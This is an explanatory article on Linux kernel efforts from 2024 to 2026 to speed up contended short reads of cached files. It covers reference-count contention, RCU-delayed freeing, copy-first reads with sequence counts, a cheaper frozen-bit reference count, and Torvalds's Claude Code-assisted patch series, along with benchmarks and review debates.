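# Linus Torvalds's Claude Code patches for faster file reads in Linux: benchmarks, regressions and merge status

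## How Linux reads cached files and why many readers slow each other down

On 10 October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and still decides what goes into it, published eight experimental patches that speed up reads when many threads read the same cached file. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, wrote the code under his direction, and one narrow test on his laptop ran about three times faster. The patches raised practical questions about who had measured the gains, which workloads became slower, and whether the code went into the official kernel.

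The kernel is the part of an operating system that allocates memory and processor time and controls the disks. To read a file, a program requests the data from the kernel. Since disks are much slower than memory, the kernel keeps recently used file data in memory, in the page cache. Normal reads and writes go through this cache, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, although a program can bypass it by opening a file with the O_DIRECT flag. The cache holds its data in folios, each made up of one or more pages of memory. A page is 4,096 bytes on most PCs.

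### One small read, step by step

Suppose that a thread (one of several strands of a program that can run at the same time on different processor cores) asks for 16 bytes, starting at byte 10,000 of a file that is already in the cache. Dividing by 4,096 puts those bytes in page 2 of the file, counting from zero, 1,808 bytes from the start of the page. The kernel developer Kiryl Shutsemau (2025), in *mm/filemap*, a patch posted to the kernel mailing lists, set out what happens next:

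1. The kernel looks up page 2 in the file's index, a tree structure named the XArray, and finds the folio.
2. It tries to raise the folio's reference count by one. The count shows how many users the folio has at that moment, and the kernel frees the memory only when the count falls to zero. If the count is zero already, the attempt fails.
3. It checks that the folio still belongs to this file at this position.
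4. It copies the 16 bytes into the program's own memory.
5. It lowers the count by one.

Step 3 checks the folio after its count has been raised, because a successful step 2 doesn't guarantee that it is still the right folio. Between the reader finding the folio and raising its count, another thread may truncate the file, or the kernel may reclaim the memory because it is running low. The folio then leaves the cache, its count drops to zero, and another part of the system receives the same memory and raises the count above zero again. The reader can then raise the count successfully on memory that now belongs to something else. Torvalds (2025), in a reply to Shutsemau's patch, called this much more subtle than the code makes it look.

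In a second message that day, 27 October 2025, Torvalds traced this arrangement to a series of changes from July 2008. At the time, the function that raised the count had "speculative" in its name. He preferred the old name because the folio still needs checking even when the function succeeds. He also found code elsewhere in the kernel that appeared to rely on the function without checking properly afterwards.

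Once the reader has raised the count and the check has passed, the kernel cannot give the memory to a new owner until the reader releases it. Without the count, the kernel may reassign the memory during the copy in step 4. The most obvious result is wrong data. The reader receives bytes from another file or from another program's private memory, which would also be a security hole.

Besides returning wrong bytes, an unprotected copy could fail outright. Pedro Falcato, another kernel developer, sketched a case in which one thread finds a folio, a second frees it, and a third obtains the memory for a feature that hides secrets even from the kernel. The kernel removes such memory from its own address map, so the first thread would be copying from an address that is no longer mapped. In his reply, Torvalds (2025) accepted that an unprotected copy could contain garbage, but said that the patch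 under discussion copied into a temporary buffer and checked before the program saw anything. That check catches wrong bytes, but it comes too late if the copy itself fails.

David Hildenbrand, who also works on the kernel's memory management, had a longer list of worries, which Hugh Dickins (2025) quoted later in the discussion. The memory might by then have a different hardware protection, or it might be mapped to a device, where merely reading an address can have side effects. Shutsemau doubted the device case and wrote that he had never seen ordinary memory converted that way, even on virtual machines.

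### Why readers compete when nobody writes

The threads only read the file, but each read changes the page's reference count twice. If eight threads each do one 16-byte read from the same page, they change that count sixteen times.

This is slow because of how processors share memory. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in its own small cache, in fixed-size blocks called cache lines, which are 64 bytes long on ordinary PC processors. Many cores can hold copies of the same line as long as they only read it. Before a core can change even one byte, it must get exclusive access to the line, which invalidates every other core's copy. The next core to raise the count must fetch the line from the previous one, and then loses it when another core does the same. Kernel developers call this "bouncing", and the resulting delay is called cache-line contention.

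Changing one field also slows other processors' access to the rest of the data in the same cache line. *False Sharing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example of a reference count stored beside a name that never changes. Each time one processor changes the count, all the processors that only read the name have to reload the line. A folio's reference count is likewise stored close to other fields that a reader has to check, such as the flag showing that its data is up to date. According to the note that accompanied the document when it was added to the kernel, the problem can be worse on newer machines with hundreds of processors.

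The slowdown can be calculated from measurements in Shutsemau's posting. He ran 16 threads on an unmodified kernel, first with all of them reading the same 4 KiB file, which fits in a single page, and then with the threads reading different files. The posting does not name the processor. The throughput figures below are his, and dividing them by the size of each read gives the reads per second.

| Bytes per read | Same file, MiB/s | Different files, MiB/s | Same file, million reads/s | Different files, million reads/s |
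|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.96 | 27.56 | 11.5 | 28.9 |
| 32 | 350.8 | 886.2 | 11.5 | 29.0 |
| 256 | 2,798 | 7,009.6 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| 1,024 | 10,780 | 27,040 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
| 4,096 | 43,700 | 103,800 | 11.2 | 26.6 |

Threads sharing a page completed about 60 percent fewer reads per second than threads reading different files. With 16 threads reading continuously, a one-byte read took about 0.55 microseconds when the files differed and 1.4 when the threads shared one, so contention added about 0.8 microseconds. It added the same amount to a 4,096-byte read. The size of the read made almost no difference to the number of reads per second because copying 4,096 bytes instead of one took only about 0.05 microseconds longer.

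So the penalty is a fixed delay per read, and on this machine it was far longer than the time needed to copy a whole page. Small reads suffer most because a program that fetches a page 16 bytes at a time incurs the delay 256 times instead of once. Copying time starts to matter for larger reads. In a second set of tests, on 1 MiB files, a read of 32,768 bytes took about twice as long as a read of 4,096 bytes, even when the threads used different files.

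When all 16 threads read the same 1 MiB file, throughput was only about 4 to 7 percent lower than when they read different files. This is probably because the threads were spread over many folios, each with its own reference count, and seldom accessed the same one at the same time. Heavy contention requires many threads making short reads from the same small region of a file.

In a message to Torvalds, Matthew Wilcox (2023) recalled one such workload, a system that the developer Ben LaHaise had once worked on. It read a few dozen to a few hundred bytes at a time, always from the page cache, and contention on the reference count limited its speed. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* made the looser claim that the problem might arise with shared libraries, databases and web servers.

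OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс экспериментирует с генерацией изменений к ядру через AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the October patches, gives 99.92 percent as the share of time that eight threads spend waiting for the counter. This cannot be a share of total running time, because removing the counter would then make reads more than a thousand times faster, and Torvalds measured a speedup of about three times.

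### RCU and the grace period

The reference count protects a reader by recording that it is using an item, and making that record is the slow part. RCU, short for read-copy-update, protects readers without such a record, and the kernel has long used it elsewhere. The Linux kernel documentation's *RCU Concepts* explains that RCU splits destruction into two steps. A thread first makes an item impossible to find, then destroys it only after a grace period. That period is long enough for every reader that might already have found the item to finish with it.

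Applied to a cached folio, with one reader and one thread that wants to free the memory, the order of events would be this:

| Moment | Reader | Thread freeing the memory |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Enters a read section and finds the folio in the index | |
| 2 | Starts copying | Removes the folio from the index, so that no new reader can find it |
| 3 | Continues copying from intact memory | Hands the folio to RCU for later freeing; the grace period begins |
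| 4 | Finishes copying and leaves the read section | Gets on with other work |
| 5 | | The grace period ends and the kernel frees the memory for reuse |

A second reader that arrives at moment 3 does not find the folio and has to read the data from disk again. Freeing the folio cannot harm this reader, so the kernel does not have to keep the memory for it.

The reader in the table changes no shared counter. According to the Linux kernel documentation, RCU readers can avoid the atomic operations (changes to memory that no other core can interrupt) and cache misses that slow down machines with several processors. *What is RCU?*, part of that documentation, raises the question of how the kernel can tell that readers have finished if they don't report it. In the simplest form of RCU, a reader may not give up its processor in the middle of a read section. Once every processor has switched to another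 task since a given moment, all readers that were active at that moment must have finished. Kernels that allow readers to be interrupted mid-section track them in other ways, still without a single counter that every reader has to change.

The page cache already uses RCU to keep its index from being freed while readers look up folios in it. But Torvalds notes that the freeing of the folios themselves "isn't actually RCU-delayed", so the kernel can reuse a folio's memory as soon as its reference count reaches zero, without waiting for a grace period. This is why readers need both the count in step 2 and the check in step 3.

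Developers had considered extending the delay to folios well before 2026. Torvalds suggested it to Wilcox in February 2023. In October 2025, Hildenbrand said he preferred to postpone optimizing short reads until the kernel freed folios under RCU, because he wanted a guarantee that nobody had reused the folio during a read. The October series frees folios under RCU. As Sourav Rudra (2026) pointed out in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, this leaves memory idle until the grace period ends.

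### How a patch reaches the official kernel

A developer normally starts a kernel change as a patch, or a series of patches, on their own branch, a line of development separate from the official source. They then send it to the relevant mailing lists. Shutsemau addressed his short-read patch to Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, and to Torvalds, Wilcox, Hildenbrand and several filesystem developers, and copied three public lists. Anyone on the lists can object, and the developer may have to post several versions.

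If the reviewers are satisfied, a maintainer applies the patch to their own tree and adds a sign-off line. Torvalds later pulls a batch of patches from that tree into mainline, the official source from which he makes releases. He takes new features during the merge window, roughly the two weeks after each release. For example, on 21 August 2026 he pulled a collection of memory-management changes from Morton for Linux 7.3. One of them, by Chi Zhiling, slightly sped up page-cache reads, the code at issue here (Linux kernel commit log, 2026).

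Weeks can pass between writing a patch and merging it. A page-cache cleanup by Zi Yan, also in the Linux kernel's log, is dated 17 May 2026 and was committed on 21 June. Torvalds merged a batch of changes from Morton's tree on 23 June.

After the merge window closes, Torvalds publishes a series of test versions called release candidates, such as 7.3-rc2. A new one comes out on most Sundays, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. This period is for repairs, and Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI-generated code fixes bloating the Linux kernel* described his irritation at late submissions that did not fix regressions, which are slowdowns or breakages caused by a recent change.

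Torvalds based the October series on 7.3-rc6, long after the window for new features in 7.3 had closed. On the usual schedule, its first chance to enter mainline was the merge window after that release, and Rudra noted that the commit message gave no target release. The branch, noref-filemap-read-with-llm, is in Torvalds's own repository, alongside the mainline branch. Publishing it there let others read and test the code but did not make it part of Linux.

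## Earlier attempts to read without a reference, 2024 and 2025

Before the October series, Torvalds contributed to two patches that let a thread copy from a cached folio without raising its reference count. Neither patch delayed reuse of the folio's memory, so a reader copied the data into a kernel buffer, then checked whether the copy was valid before passing it on.

### Slow 64-byte reads, February 2024

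The first patch came out of an argument about writes. In *Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO*, Luis Chamberlain (2024) asked why a machine with 1 TiB of memory wrote about 7 GiB/s through the page cache but 86 GiB/s when it bypassed the cache. On 25 February, Wilcox added that random 64-byte reads were also slow, and that the atomic operations on the reference count were the bottleneck.

Wilcox described the workload from memory. A customer's system wrote millions of 64-byte log entries per second and occasionally read back an entry from the last few seconds, which was still in the cache. The customer had built its own kernel that read without the count and had seen a speedup, but Wilcox gave no figure. In *Measuring and improving buffered I/O*, an article for the kernel news site LWN, Jake Edge (2024) reported him as saying that the customer was real and large. Wilcox corrected this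 in a comment below the article, saying the customer was real but neither large nor his. Its machines had 4 KiB pages, and he expected more contention with 64 KiB pages.

The customer's kernel looked up the page, copied the bytes into a buffer, and looked up the page again to check that it was still there. Wilcox saw a rare way for this to fail. After the first lookup, the kernel frees the page and reuses it for its own data, which the reader copies. The kernel then frees the page again and happens to put it back at the same place in the same file. The second lookup finds the expected page, so the program receives secret kernel data. Kent Overstreet, the author of the bcachefs filesystem, replied that the standard fix was a number that changes each time the page is reused.

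Torvalds at first opposed reading without a reference. He argued that it is unusual for many processors to read the same page at once, so the page's cache line does not normally bounce between them. He also thought that developers were misreading their profiles (records of where processor time goes). An x86 processor finishes earlier work before it completes an atomic operation, and the profile attributes some of that waiting to the atomic operation. Every write to the customer's log took a lock on the whole file, and he expected threads to queue for that lock long before they competed for the page's reference count.

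By the next day Torvalds had gone through the read code and found no locks, only the raising and lowering of the reference count. He still suspected that tiny reads mattered mainly in benchmarks. He wrote that the overhead of entering the kernel, especially with its defences against processor security flaws, should be "orders of magnitude higher than two atomic accesses". Wilcox conceded that the customer's experience predated those defences. The machine was an appliance that would probably run with them switched off, which made the case even less typical.

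### Torvalds's patch and its tests

Torvalds nevertheless posted a patch later that day, 26 February 2024, with a warning that he had not tested it at all. The kernel's read function already set aside 128 bytes of temporary memory for a list of folios. He used the same space as a buffer before the function needed it for the list. If a read was shorter than 128 bytes and did not cross a page boundary, the code worked as follows:

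1. It entered an RCU read section and looked up the folio.
2. It switched to the ordinary path if the folio's data was not up to date, or if the reader had other duties, such as fetching the next part of the file from disk.
3. It copied the bytes into the buffer.
4. It looked at the same place in the index again, and switched to the ordinary path if the folio there had changed.
5. It copied the bytes from the buffer to the program.

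This was the customer's method, including the flaw Wilcox had described. Torvalds accepted that the code was technically wrong on that point but doubted it mattered in practice. He also thought it probably needed a memory barrier, an instruction that keeps a processor from reordering the copy and the check.

An hour later Torvalds reported that the patched kernel started. He had run 64 threads, each repeatedly reading 64 bytes from the start of a file, on a machine with 32 cores and 64 hardware threads. This should have been a favourable case, but he was "still not entirely convinced it makes a difference". He had looked only at the profile and had not measured throughput, so his test is weak evidence about speed. He left the patch for anyone who wanted to develop it further.

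Overstreet measured throughput on a Ryzen 5950X, using eight jobs of the benchmark program fio to read 64 bytes at a time from random positions in a 1 GB file. With the patch, the rate rose from roughly 16.7 million to 21.4 million reads per second, an increase of 28 percent, which he rounded to 25. Torvalds and Wilcox both objected that the patch could not have affected the test, because Overstreet had described the reads as "4k". He replied that this was a slip and that the reads were 64 bytes.

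A file of that size fills about 260,000 pages, so the eight jobs probably rarely read the same page at the same moment. Most of the gain must then have come from skipping the count and the rest of the ordinary path, rather than from ending contention. The time per read fell by about 22 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that entering the kernel takes orders of magnitude longer. However, it was a rough test on one machine, and Overstreet presented it that way.

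In May 2024 Chamberlain ran a filesystem test suite on the patched kernel, using one configuration of the XFS filesystem. Two tests failed, one in about half the runs. Torvalds could not see how his change would cause either failure, and asked for someone who knew the tests to investigate. His message was the last in the discussion.

At a developers' summit that spring, according to Edge, Chamberlain said that Torvalds did not want to take the patch further and that he himself was still testing whether it crashed. Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 filesystem, knew of no real application that needed random 64-byte reads and questioned whether the work was worth doing without a customer. So the patch stalled with known faults, two unexplained test failures and little agreement that the problem was important.

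A story that Torvalds kept running the patch on his own laptop is unconfirmed. The only machine he mentioned when he posted and tested the patch was the one with 32 cores.

### The alternative already on the table

In the same exchange, Torvalds returned to his 2023 suggestion of freeing folios under RCU, an approach later used in the October series. He worried mainly about what would happen when memory ran low. Wilcox had already considered and rejected the idea because file data takes up so much memory that too much of it might be waiting for reuse at once.

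The size of that risk depends on how fast the kernel recycles cached data and how long a grace period lasts. Overstreet expected gigabytes per second to pass through RCU, and tens of gigabytes on high-end systems. Paul McKenney, who maintains RCU, put grace periods at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 10 GB per second and 100 milliseconds, about 1 GB would be waiting to be freed at any moment. A large server could spare that much memory, and a small machine would recycle data far more slowly.

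Overstreet wanted a running count of the memory waiting to be freed and a way to hurry RCU when memory was short. Dave Chinner, an XFS developer, had never seen this delay cause allocation failures with the kernel's other caches, and he asked for figures showing a real problem. McKenney proposed making the change and seeing whether the system ran out of memory. He was still asking for that experiment when his exchange with Overstreet ended on 5 March 2024.

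### Shutsemau's fast short reads, October 2025

On 17 October 2025, Shutsemau posted a patch that again copied first and checked later. Its measurements of the unmodified kernel appear in the previous section. He credited Torvalds as co-developer, and several of the patch's checks match those in the 2024 code. The patch raised the limit from just under 128 bytes to 1,024 and fixed the flaw that Wilcox had found.

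The fix was a sequence count, a number stored with each file's index that changes whenever the kernel deletes a folio from that index. The kernel can then detect that a folio has left the cache and later returned to the same place, because the number will have changed. Since only deletions change the number, every core can keep its own copy while the file stays in the cache, and none has to wait for another.

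For a read of up to 1,024 bytes, the code does the following:

1. It enters an RCU read section and reads the sequence count. If a deletion is under way at that moment, it gives up and uses the ordinary path.
2. It looks up the folio and makes the same kinds of checks as the 2024 patch. It also makes sure that the read does not run past the end of the file.
3. It copies the bytes into a 1,024-byte buffer on the kernel's stack, the small area of memory that a running function uses for temporary data.
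4. It reads the sequence count again. If the number has changed, it discards the copy and uses the ordinary path, which raises the reference count.
5. It leaves the read section and copies the bytes from the buffer to the program.

Shutsemau's description puts the lookup before the first reading of the count, but his code reads the count first, as described here. If a reader found the folio and another thread deleted it before the reader noted the count, the count would already include the deletion. It would then look unchanged at the second reading, and the reader would accept bytes from memory that might have been reallocated.

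The buffer limits the read size. Kernel stacks are small, and this function runs when many others may already be using the stack. Shutsemau considered 1,024 bytes reasonable.

Because one count covers the whole file, deleting any folio also sends every fast read in progress on that file to the ordinary path, even reads of other pages. The copying those reads have already done is wasted.

### What the patch gained and lost

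Shutsemau ran the same 16-thread tests with the patch applied. The figures are his mean throughputs in MiB/s, with the percentage changes calculated from them.

| File size | Bytes per read | Same file, before | Same file, after | Change | Different files, before | Different files, after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 KiB | 1 | 10.96 | 30.42 | +178% | 27.56 | 30.4 | +10% |
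| 4 KiB | 32 | 350.8 | 980.6 | +180% | 886.2 | 981.8 | +11% |
| 4 KiB | 256 | 2,798 | 7,641.4 | +173% | 7,009.6 | 7,653.6 | +9% |
| 4 KiB | 1,024 | 10,780 | 29,280 | +172% | 27,040 | 29,320 | +8% |
| 4 KiB | 4,096 | 43,700 | 48,420 | +11% | 103,800 | 102,000 | −1.7% |
| 1 MiB | 1 | 26.38 | 30.38 | +15% | 27.34 | 30.36 | +11% |
| 1 MiB | 32 | 824.4 | 977.8 | +19% | 877.2 | 975.8 | +11% |
| 1 MiB | 256 | 6,494 | 7,619.8 | +17% | 6,992.8 | 7,625 | +9% |
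| 1 MiB | 1,024 | 24,960 | 29,100 | +17% | 26,840 | 29,180 | +9% |
| 1 MiB | 4,096 | 94,420 | 95,260 | +0.9% | 100,520 | 99,760 | −0.8% |
| 1 MiB | 32,768 | 386,000 | 368,600 | −4.5% | 402,400 | 397,400 | −1.2% |

For reads of up to 1,024 bytes, threads reading the same 4 KiB file ran as fast as threads reading different files, and 2.7 to 2.8 times faster than on the unmodified kernel. A one-byte read took about 0.5 microseconds whether or not the threads shared a page, compared with 1.4 microseconds on the unmodified kernel when they did.

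Even without contention, threads gained 8 to 11 percent, so the second copy took less time than the work it replaced, at least at these sizes. In February 2024 Torvalds had expected the opposite outside artificial benchmarks. These tests were artificial too, but Shutsemau also timed a kernel build, which is ordinary work. It took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3, a saving of 1.2 percent and well outside the error he reported.

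Four averages fell. The largest drop, 4.5 percent for 32,768-byte reads of one shared file, is also the least certain, because results in that test varied by about 10 percent from run to run. The 1.7 percent drop for 4,096-byte reads of different small files is better supported, because it was about four times the standard deviation of the unmodified kernel's results.

All four drops were in reads too long for the buffer, which go through the ordinary path after a brief extra check. Reads of 4,096 bytes from a shared 4 KiB file also took that path and still raised and lowered the count, yet they became 11 percent faster. Something other than the new method must have caused this, perhaps a change in how the compiler or the kernel arranged code and data in memory. The small gains and losses in the long reads may have similar causes.

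### The review

Reviewers mostly accepted the speedup and asked whether the copy was safe. Falcato showed that the posted code was faulty because memory can vanish from the kernel's own address map, and the sequence count Torvalds relied on could not catch this. Replying to Torvalds, he proposed a copying routine that returns an error in this situation instead of crashing. Shutsemau agreed and thanked him for finding the problem.

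The same routine addressed part of Hildenbrand's concern about memory with unusual hardware protection, such as memory tagging, an Arm feature that blocks access when a pointer and the memory it points to carry different tags. Shutsemau did not know how a stray read would behave on tagged memory. Another developer, Yang Shi, believed that the routine also skipped the tag check, but he was writing from recollection.

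Chinner objected that a fast read could return a mixture of old data and zeros when a program cuts off the end of a file or punches a hole in the middle. If the cut falls inside a folio, the kernel overwrites part of that folio with zeros and keeps it in the cache. Nothing is deleted from the cache, so the sequence count doesn't change and the fast read doesn't detect the overwrite. Torvalds replied that the ordinary path had no protection against this either. Its reference count only keeps the folio from going away, and the sequence count already detected when a folio had gone away.

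Chinner did not accept that excuse. He described an operation that removes a section from a file and moves the later data up to close the gap. Both the old and the new contents at a given position may be non-zero, so a reader that sees zeros there has received data that was never in the file. Jan Kara, a filesystem developer at SUSE, answered that the weakness was real but that ext4 users had long been exposed to it, because ext4 already let reads overlap with the zeroing, and programs had come to tolerate a mixture of old and new data. For the operation that closes the gap, ext4 removes all the affected folios from the cache, so a reader gets either the old data or the new. Kara did not think the patch changed anything in this case.

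On 27 October Hugh Dickins identified a gap in the new check. The kernel sometimes migrates a page, moving its contents to a different place in memory and pointing the file's index there. Migration does not call the function that deletes folios, so it leaves the sequence count unchanged. It freezes the old folio's reference count to prevent new references, but a fast reader never looks at that count. The reader could keep copying from the old memory after the kernel had reallocated it, and the final check would still pass.

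Dickins suggested that migration would also have to update the sequence count, and warned that every other place in the kernel that freezes a reference count needed checking for the same mistake. He called the patch a fundamental change to the assumptions behind the page cache, and agreed with Chinner that a special path for a niche case gave developers too much to keep in mind.

Torvalds answered the general complaint but did not address migration. He was surprised that people found the patch frightening when the existing code did "*much* more scary things". He thought that raising the count before checking the folio carried the same risk as copying first and checking later, only harder to see, and that developers were comfortable with it because it was old. He also objected to calling a threefold gain "niche" when the problem had affected at least one real customer.

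Hildenbrand pointed out that the existing code may briefly change the reference count of the wrong folio, but it does not read the contents until it has confirmed that the folio is the right one and secured it, whereas Shutsemau's code reads the contents first. This is a strong answer, because the faults that Falcato and Dickins found both come from reading memory before securing it. Hildenbrand preferred to free folios under RCU, which would remove that danger. Torvalds agreed that the idea was worth exploring but did not think this patch was reason enough to do it.

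Torvalds also said that he would not push the patch very hard, and it does not appear to have entered mainline. In June 2026 Chi Zhiling proposed a small improvement to cached reads and still described short reads as going through the function that collects folios on the ordinary path. This is only indirect evidence, because reads of 1,024 to 4,096 bytes would take that route even with Shutsemau's patch. Meanwhile, a developer named Gladyshev had tried keeping the reference count but reducing the overhead of changing it.

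## The attempt to make the reference count cheaper, 2025 and 2026

Ilya Gladyshev's faster reference count kept the protection that the copy-first patches had given up. He posted the first version, *[RFC PATCH 0/2] mm*, on 19 December 2025. He developed it with Ivan Gorbunov as an alternative to the two earlier patches, and Torvalds later told Wilcox that Shutsemau's patch had helped prompt the work. By June 2026 it had reached version 4.

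### Why raising the count is slow

In the unmodified kernel, a count of zero has a special meaning. The folio is either free or frozen, which means that some part of the kernel has claimed it for itself, for example to migrate it. A reader must never turn that zero into a one, so it can't simply add one to whatever the counter holds. It does this instead:

1. It reads the counter, and gives up if the value is zero.
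2. It works out the next value, which is one higher.
3. It issues a compare-and-exchange, an atomic instruction that stores the new value only if the counter still holds the old one.
4. If another core has changed the counter in the meantime, the instruction fails, and the reader tries again with the current value.

Suppose eight cores all read the value 5 from the counter. The first to finish changes it to 6, and the other seven fail because the counter no longer holds 5. If they all retry with 6, one succeeds and six fail. In the worst case, the eight cores need 36 attempts in total instead of eight, and each attempt needs exclusive access to the same cache line.

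Torvalds pointed out a second inefficiency in February 2026. Step 1 fetches a copy of the cache line that other cores may share, and step 3 then requires exclusive access to the line, so one reader can cause two transfers. Lowering the count is simpler because the kernel subtracts one in a single atomic operation and then checks the result.

### A separate mark for frozen folios

Gladyshev's patch stops using zero to mean "frozen" and uses the highest bit of the 32-bit counter instead. The code in Gladyshev (2026), in *[PATCH v4 2/2] mm*, distinguishes these states:

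| Counter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2,147,483,647 | In use |
| 0 | No users left; the kernel is about to freeze and free the folio |
| Highest bit set | Frozen or free |

A reader can now add one to the count with a single atomic instruction that always succeeds, then check the highest bit of the result. If that bit is clear, the reader holds a reference. Otherwise the attempt to take one has failed, and the extra count stays in the lower bits, where it does no harm.

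In theory, about two billion stray additions to one frozen folio would overflow the counter and clear the mark. Shutsemau, who liked the idea, warned in January 2026 that this could happen sooner than expected, because pinning a page (holding it in place, usually for a device) raises the count by much more than one. Later versions reset the counter once the stray additions pass about one billion.

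Freeing a folio takes slightly more work. The last user lowers the count to zero, and a second atomic operation then changes zero to frozen. If another thread takes a reference between the two, the second operation fails and the folio stays alive. Torvalds remarked that the patch removed no atomic operations and added new ones elsewhere. However, the page cache holds its own reference to every folio in it, so ordinary reads of a cached file don't lower the count to zero or need the extra step.

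### The measured gains

Gladyshev tested on two machines running Linux 6.15. One had two 12-core Intel Xeon E5-2690 v3 processors, and the other had two 96-core AMD EPYC 9654 processors that can each run 192 threads. Every thread repeatedly read the first 64 bytes of the same file in tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its files in memory. These are some of his results, in millions of reads per second for all threads together:

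| Machine | Threads | Unmodified | Patched | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intel | 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | +0.1% |
| Intel | 5 | 5.28 | 6.11 | +15.7% |
| Intel | 12 | 6.48 | 8.14 | +25.5% |
| Intel | 16 | 2.35 | 4.26 | +81.3% |
| Intel | 24 | 2.33 | 4.53 | +94.7% |
| AMD | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | +0.4% |
| AMD | 5 | 4.29 | 4.68 | +9.2% |
| AMD | 10 | 1.70 | 1.90 | +12.1% |
| AMD | 49 | 1.49 | 1.83 | +23.0% |
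| AMD | 168 | 0.88 | 1.25 | +41.6% |
| AMD | 353 | 0.77 | 1.35 | +74.7% |

A single thread gained nothing, because no other thread was competing for the cache line. On the Intel machine, the gain jumped once the threads no longer fit on one processor and the cache line had to move between two. On the AMD machine, the gain rose more gradually and was largest when the threads also outnumbered the cores.

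The figures all date from the first version. On 26 February 2026, Gladyshev, in *[PATCH 0/1] mm*, reposted the patch for merging and kept the old results because a quick retest had shown no difference. Versions 3, 4 and 5 reprinted them. Meanwhile, according to the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/include/linux/page_ref.h, branch v7.1.1* (2026), Shutsemau simplified the kernel's own code for raising the count in April by removing an extra check and an RCU read section. Both kernels in Gladyshev's comparison still had them, so the gain on a newer kernel could be larger or smaller.

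### Torvalds tries something simpler

Torvalds thought that if the extra transfer of the cache line was the problem, an easier solution was for the reader to skip step 1, guess that the count was one, and go straight to the compare-and-exchange. If the guess was wrong, the compare-and-exchange would fail, but the core would then have the line exclusively and should succeed on the second attempt. He posted an untested patch on 28 February and, the next day, a cleaner one that he had tested only by booting a machine with it.

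Falcato compared the methods in a small program that did nothing but change a shared counter. On his laptop, which had an AMD Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U, each operation took this many nanoseconds:

| Threads | Plain addition | Read, then compare-and-exchange | Guess first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 42.1 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| 8 | 84.8 | 112 | 140 |
| 16 | 226 | 679 | 789 |

With four or more threads, guessing was slower than the method it was meant to replace. According to Falcato, a busy folio has several users by definition, so the guess is usually wrong and the failed attempt only adds traffic. A test on a 160-core Intel server also suggested that guessing was slower, although other people were using the machine and the results varied a lot. Falcato's program isolates the operation in dispute, but he didn't claim that it represented page-cache performance.

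Torvalds conceded that he had been too optimistic. On 4 March he approved Gladyshev's approach and asked for more accurate function names and confirmation that a freed folio keeps its frozen mark until the kernel allocates it again. If the count returned to plain zero before then, a late reader could raise and lower it, and the kernel would free the same page twice.

The second request exposed a weakness, since some kernel code still set the count of unused pages to plain zero. Gladyshev argued that this would cause problems only after an unlikely combination of events. Hildenbrand called that "way, way, way too dodgy" and wanted all such code to set the frozen mark. Gorbunov, in *[PATCH v2 0/2] mm*, explained that version 2, in April, added a separate patch for this. An automated tester then found that the patched kernel crashed while starting, because Gorbunov had accidentally inverted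 a debugging check.

### A page freed and reused between two steps

Gladyshev posted version 4 on 8 June 2026. Morton replied with a link to comments from Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches. Among some minor points, it had found a race: an error that depends on the exact order in which threads act. On 20 June Gladyshev set it out step by step, and Hildenbrand added the counter's values. Threads A and B use the page for one purpose, thread C for another:

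| Step | Thread | Event | Counter afterwards |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Releases the last reference, then stalls before freezing the page | 0 |
| 2 | B | Takes a reference and uses the page normally | 1 |
| 3 | B | Releases its reference, freezes the page and frees it | Frozen |
| 4 | C | Receives the same memory for its own purpose | 1 |
| 5 | C | Releases its reference but has not yet frozen the page | 0 |
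| 6 | A | Resumes, finds zero and freezes the page | Frozen |

Programmers call this an ABA problem, in which a value changes from A to B and back to A, and a thread that compares only the value does not detect the change. Here thread A proceeds as if it were completing the release it began in step 1, and may run the cleanup routine for the page's old purpose on memory that now has a new one. Thread C then finds the page already frozen and takes no action, so the kernel frees the page only once, but possibly with the wrong cleanup routine.

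Thread A would have to stall while the page went through a complete cycle of freeing and reuse, for instance because a host computer had paused the thread's virtual machine. Gladyshev couldn't prove this impossible. He wrote that the patch had a "major (but unrealistic) flaw" unless someone more experienced knew of a reason it couldn't happen.

Torvalds answered that the count reaching zero does not by itself trigger cleanup. Every thread that reads zero tries to freeze the page, but only one succeeds, and that thread does the cleanup. Gladyshev replied that the zero a thread has read and the zero it later tries to replace "can be different zeros if the page gets reused fast enough". In a second message, Torvalds agreed that this was a kind of ABA problem but said it was harmless as long as the thread doing the cleanup chose the routine from the page itself rather than from data it had read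 earlier. He believed the kernel already worked this way.

Wilcox doubted that step 2 could happen as described. The kernel removes a page from view before it releases the last reference, so thread B should find the page gone. He acknowledged that the code might need more memory barriers to guarantee this. He also wondered why thread B's check had to succeed for the race to occur, since a thread that fails the check releases its reference too.

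Torvalds's condition may not hold everywhere. Hildenbrand found that the usual cleanup code checks the page and runs the correct cleanup in the cases he considered. But he asked about `page_frag_free()`, which returns memory to the allocator without checking what the page is now used for. If thread A were in that function and the page now belonged to a file, the kernel would skip the cleanup that a file's page needs. The list of changes for the next version does not mention this function.

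### After version 4

On 26 June, Gladyshev published a fifth version, *[PATCH v5 0/2] mm*, with the same design. It added missing debugging checks and corrected a mistake in the code that lets a virtual machine gain or give up memory while running. Mike Rapoport, another memory-management developer, reported that a kernel test for handling faulty memory failed with the patches applied. Morton passed on more comments from the AI reviewer. There is no known reply to either message and no known sixth version.

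The patches were not among the memory-management changes for Linux 7.3, according to the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/mm/filemap.c, branch v7.3-rc1* (2026). Only a preparatory cleanup by Gladyshev, which removed an unused option from the functions involved, had entered mainline by Linux 7.1. His main patch still had Torvalds's approval in June, so the delay is more likely due to the failing test and the unanswered comments than to opposition to the idea.

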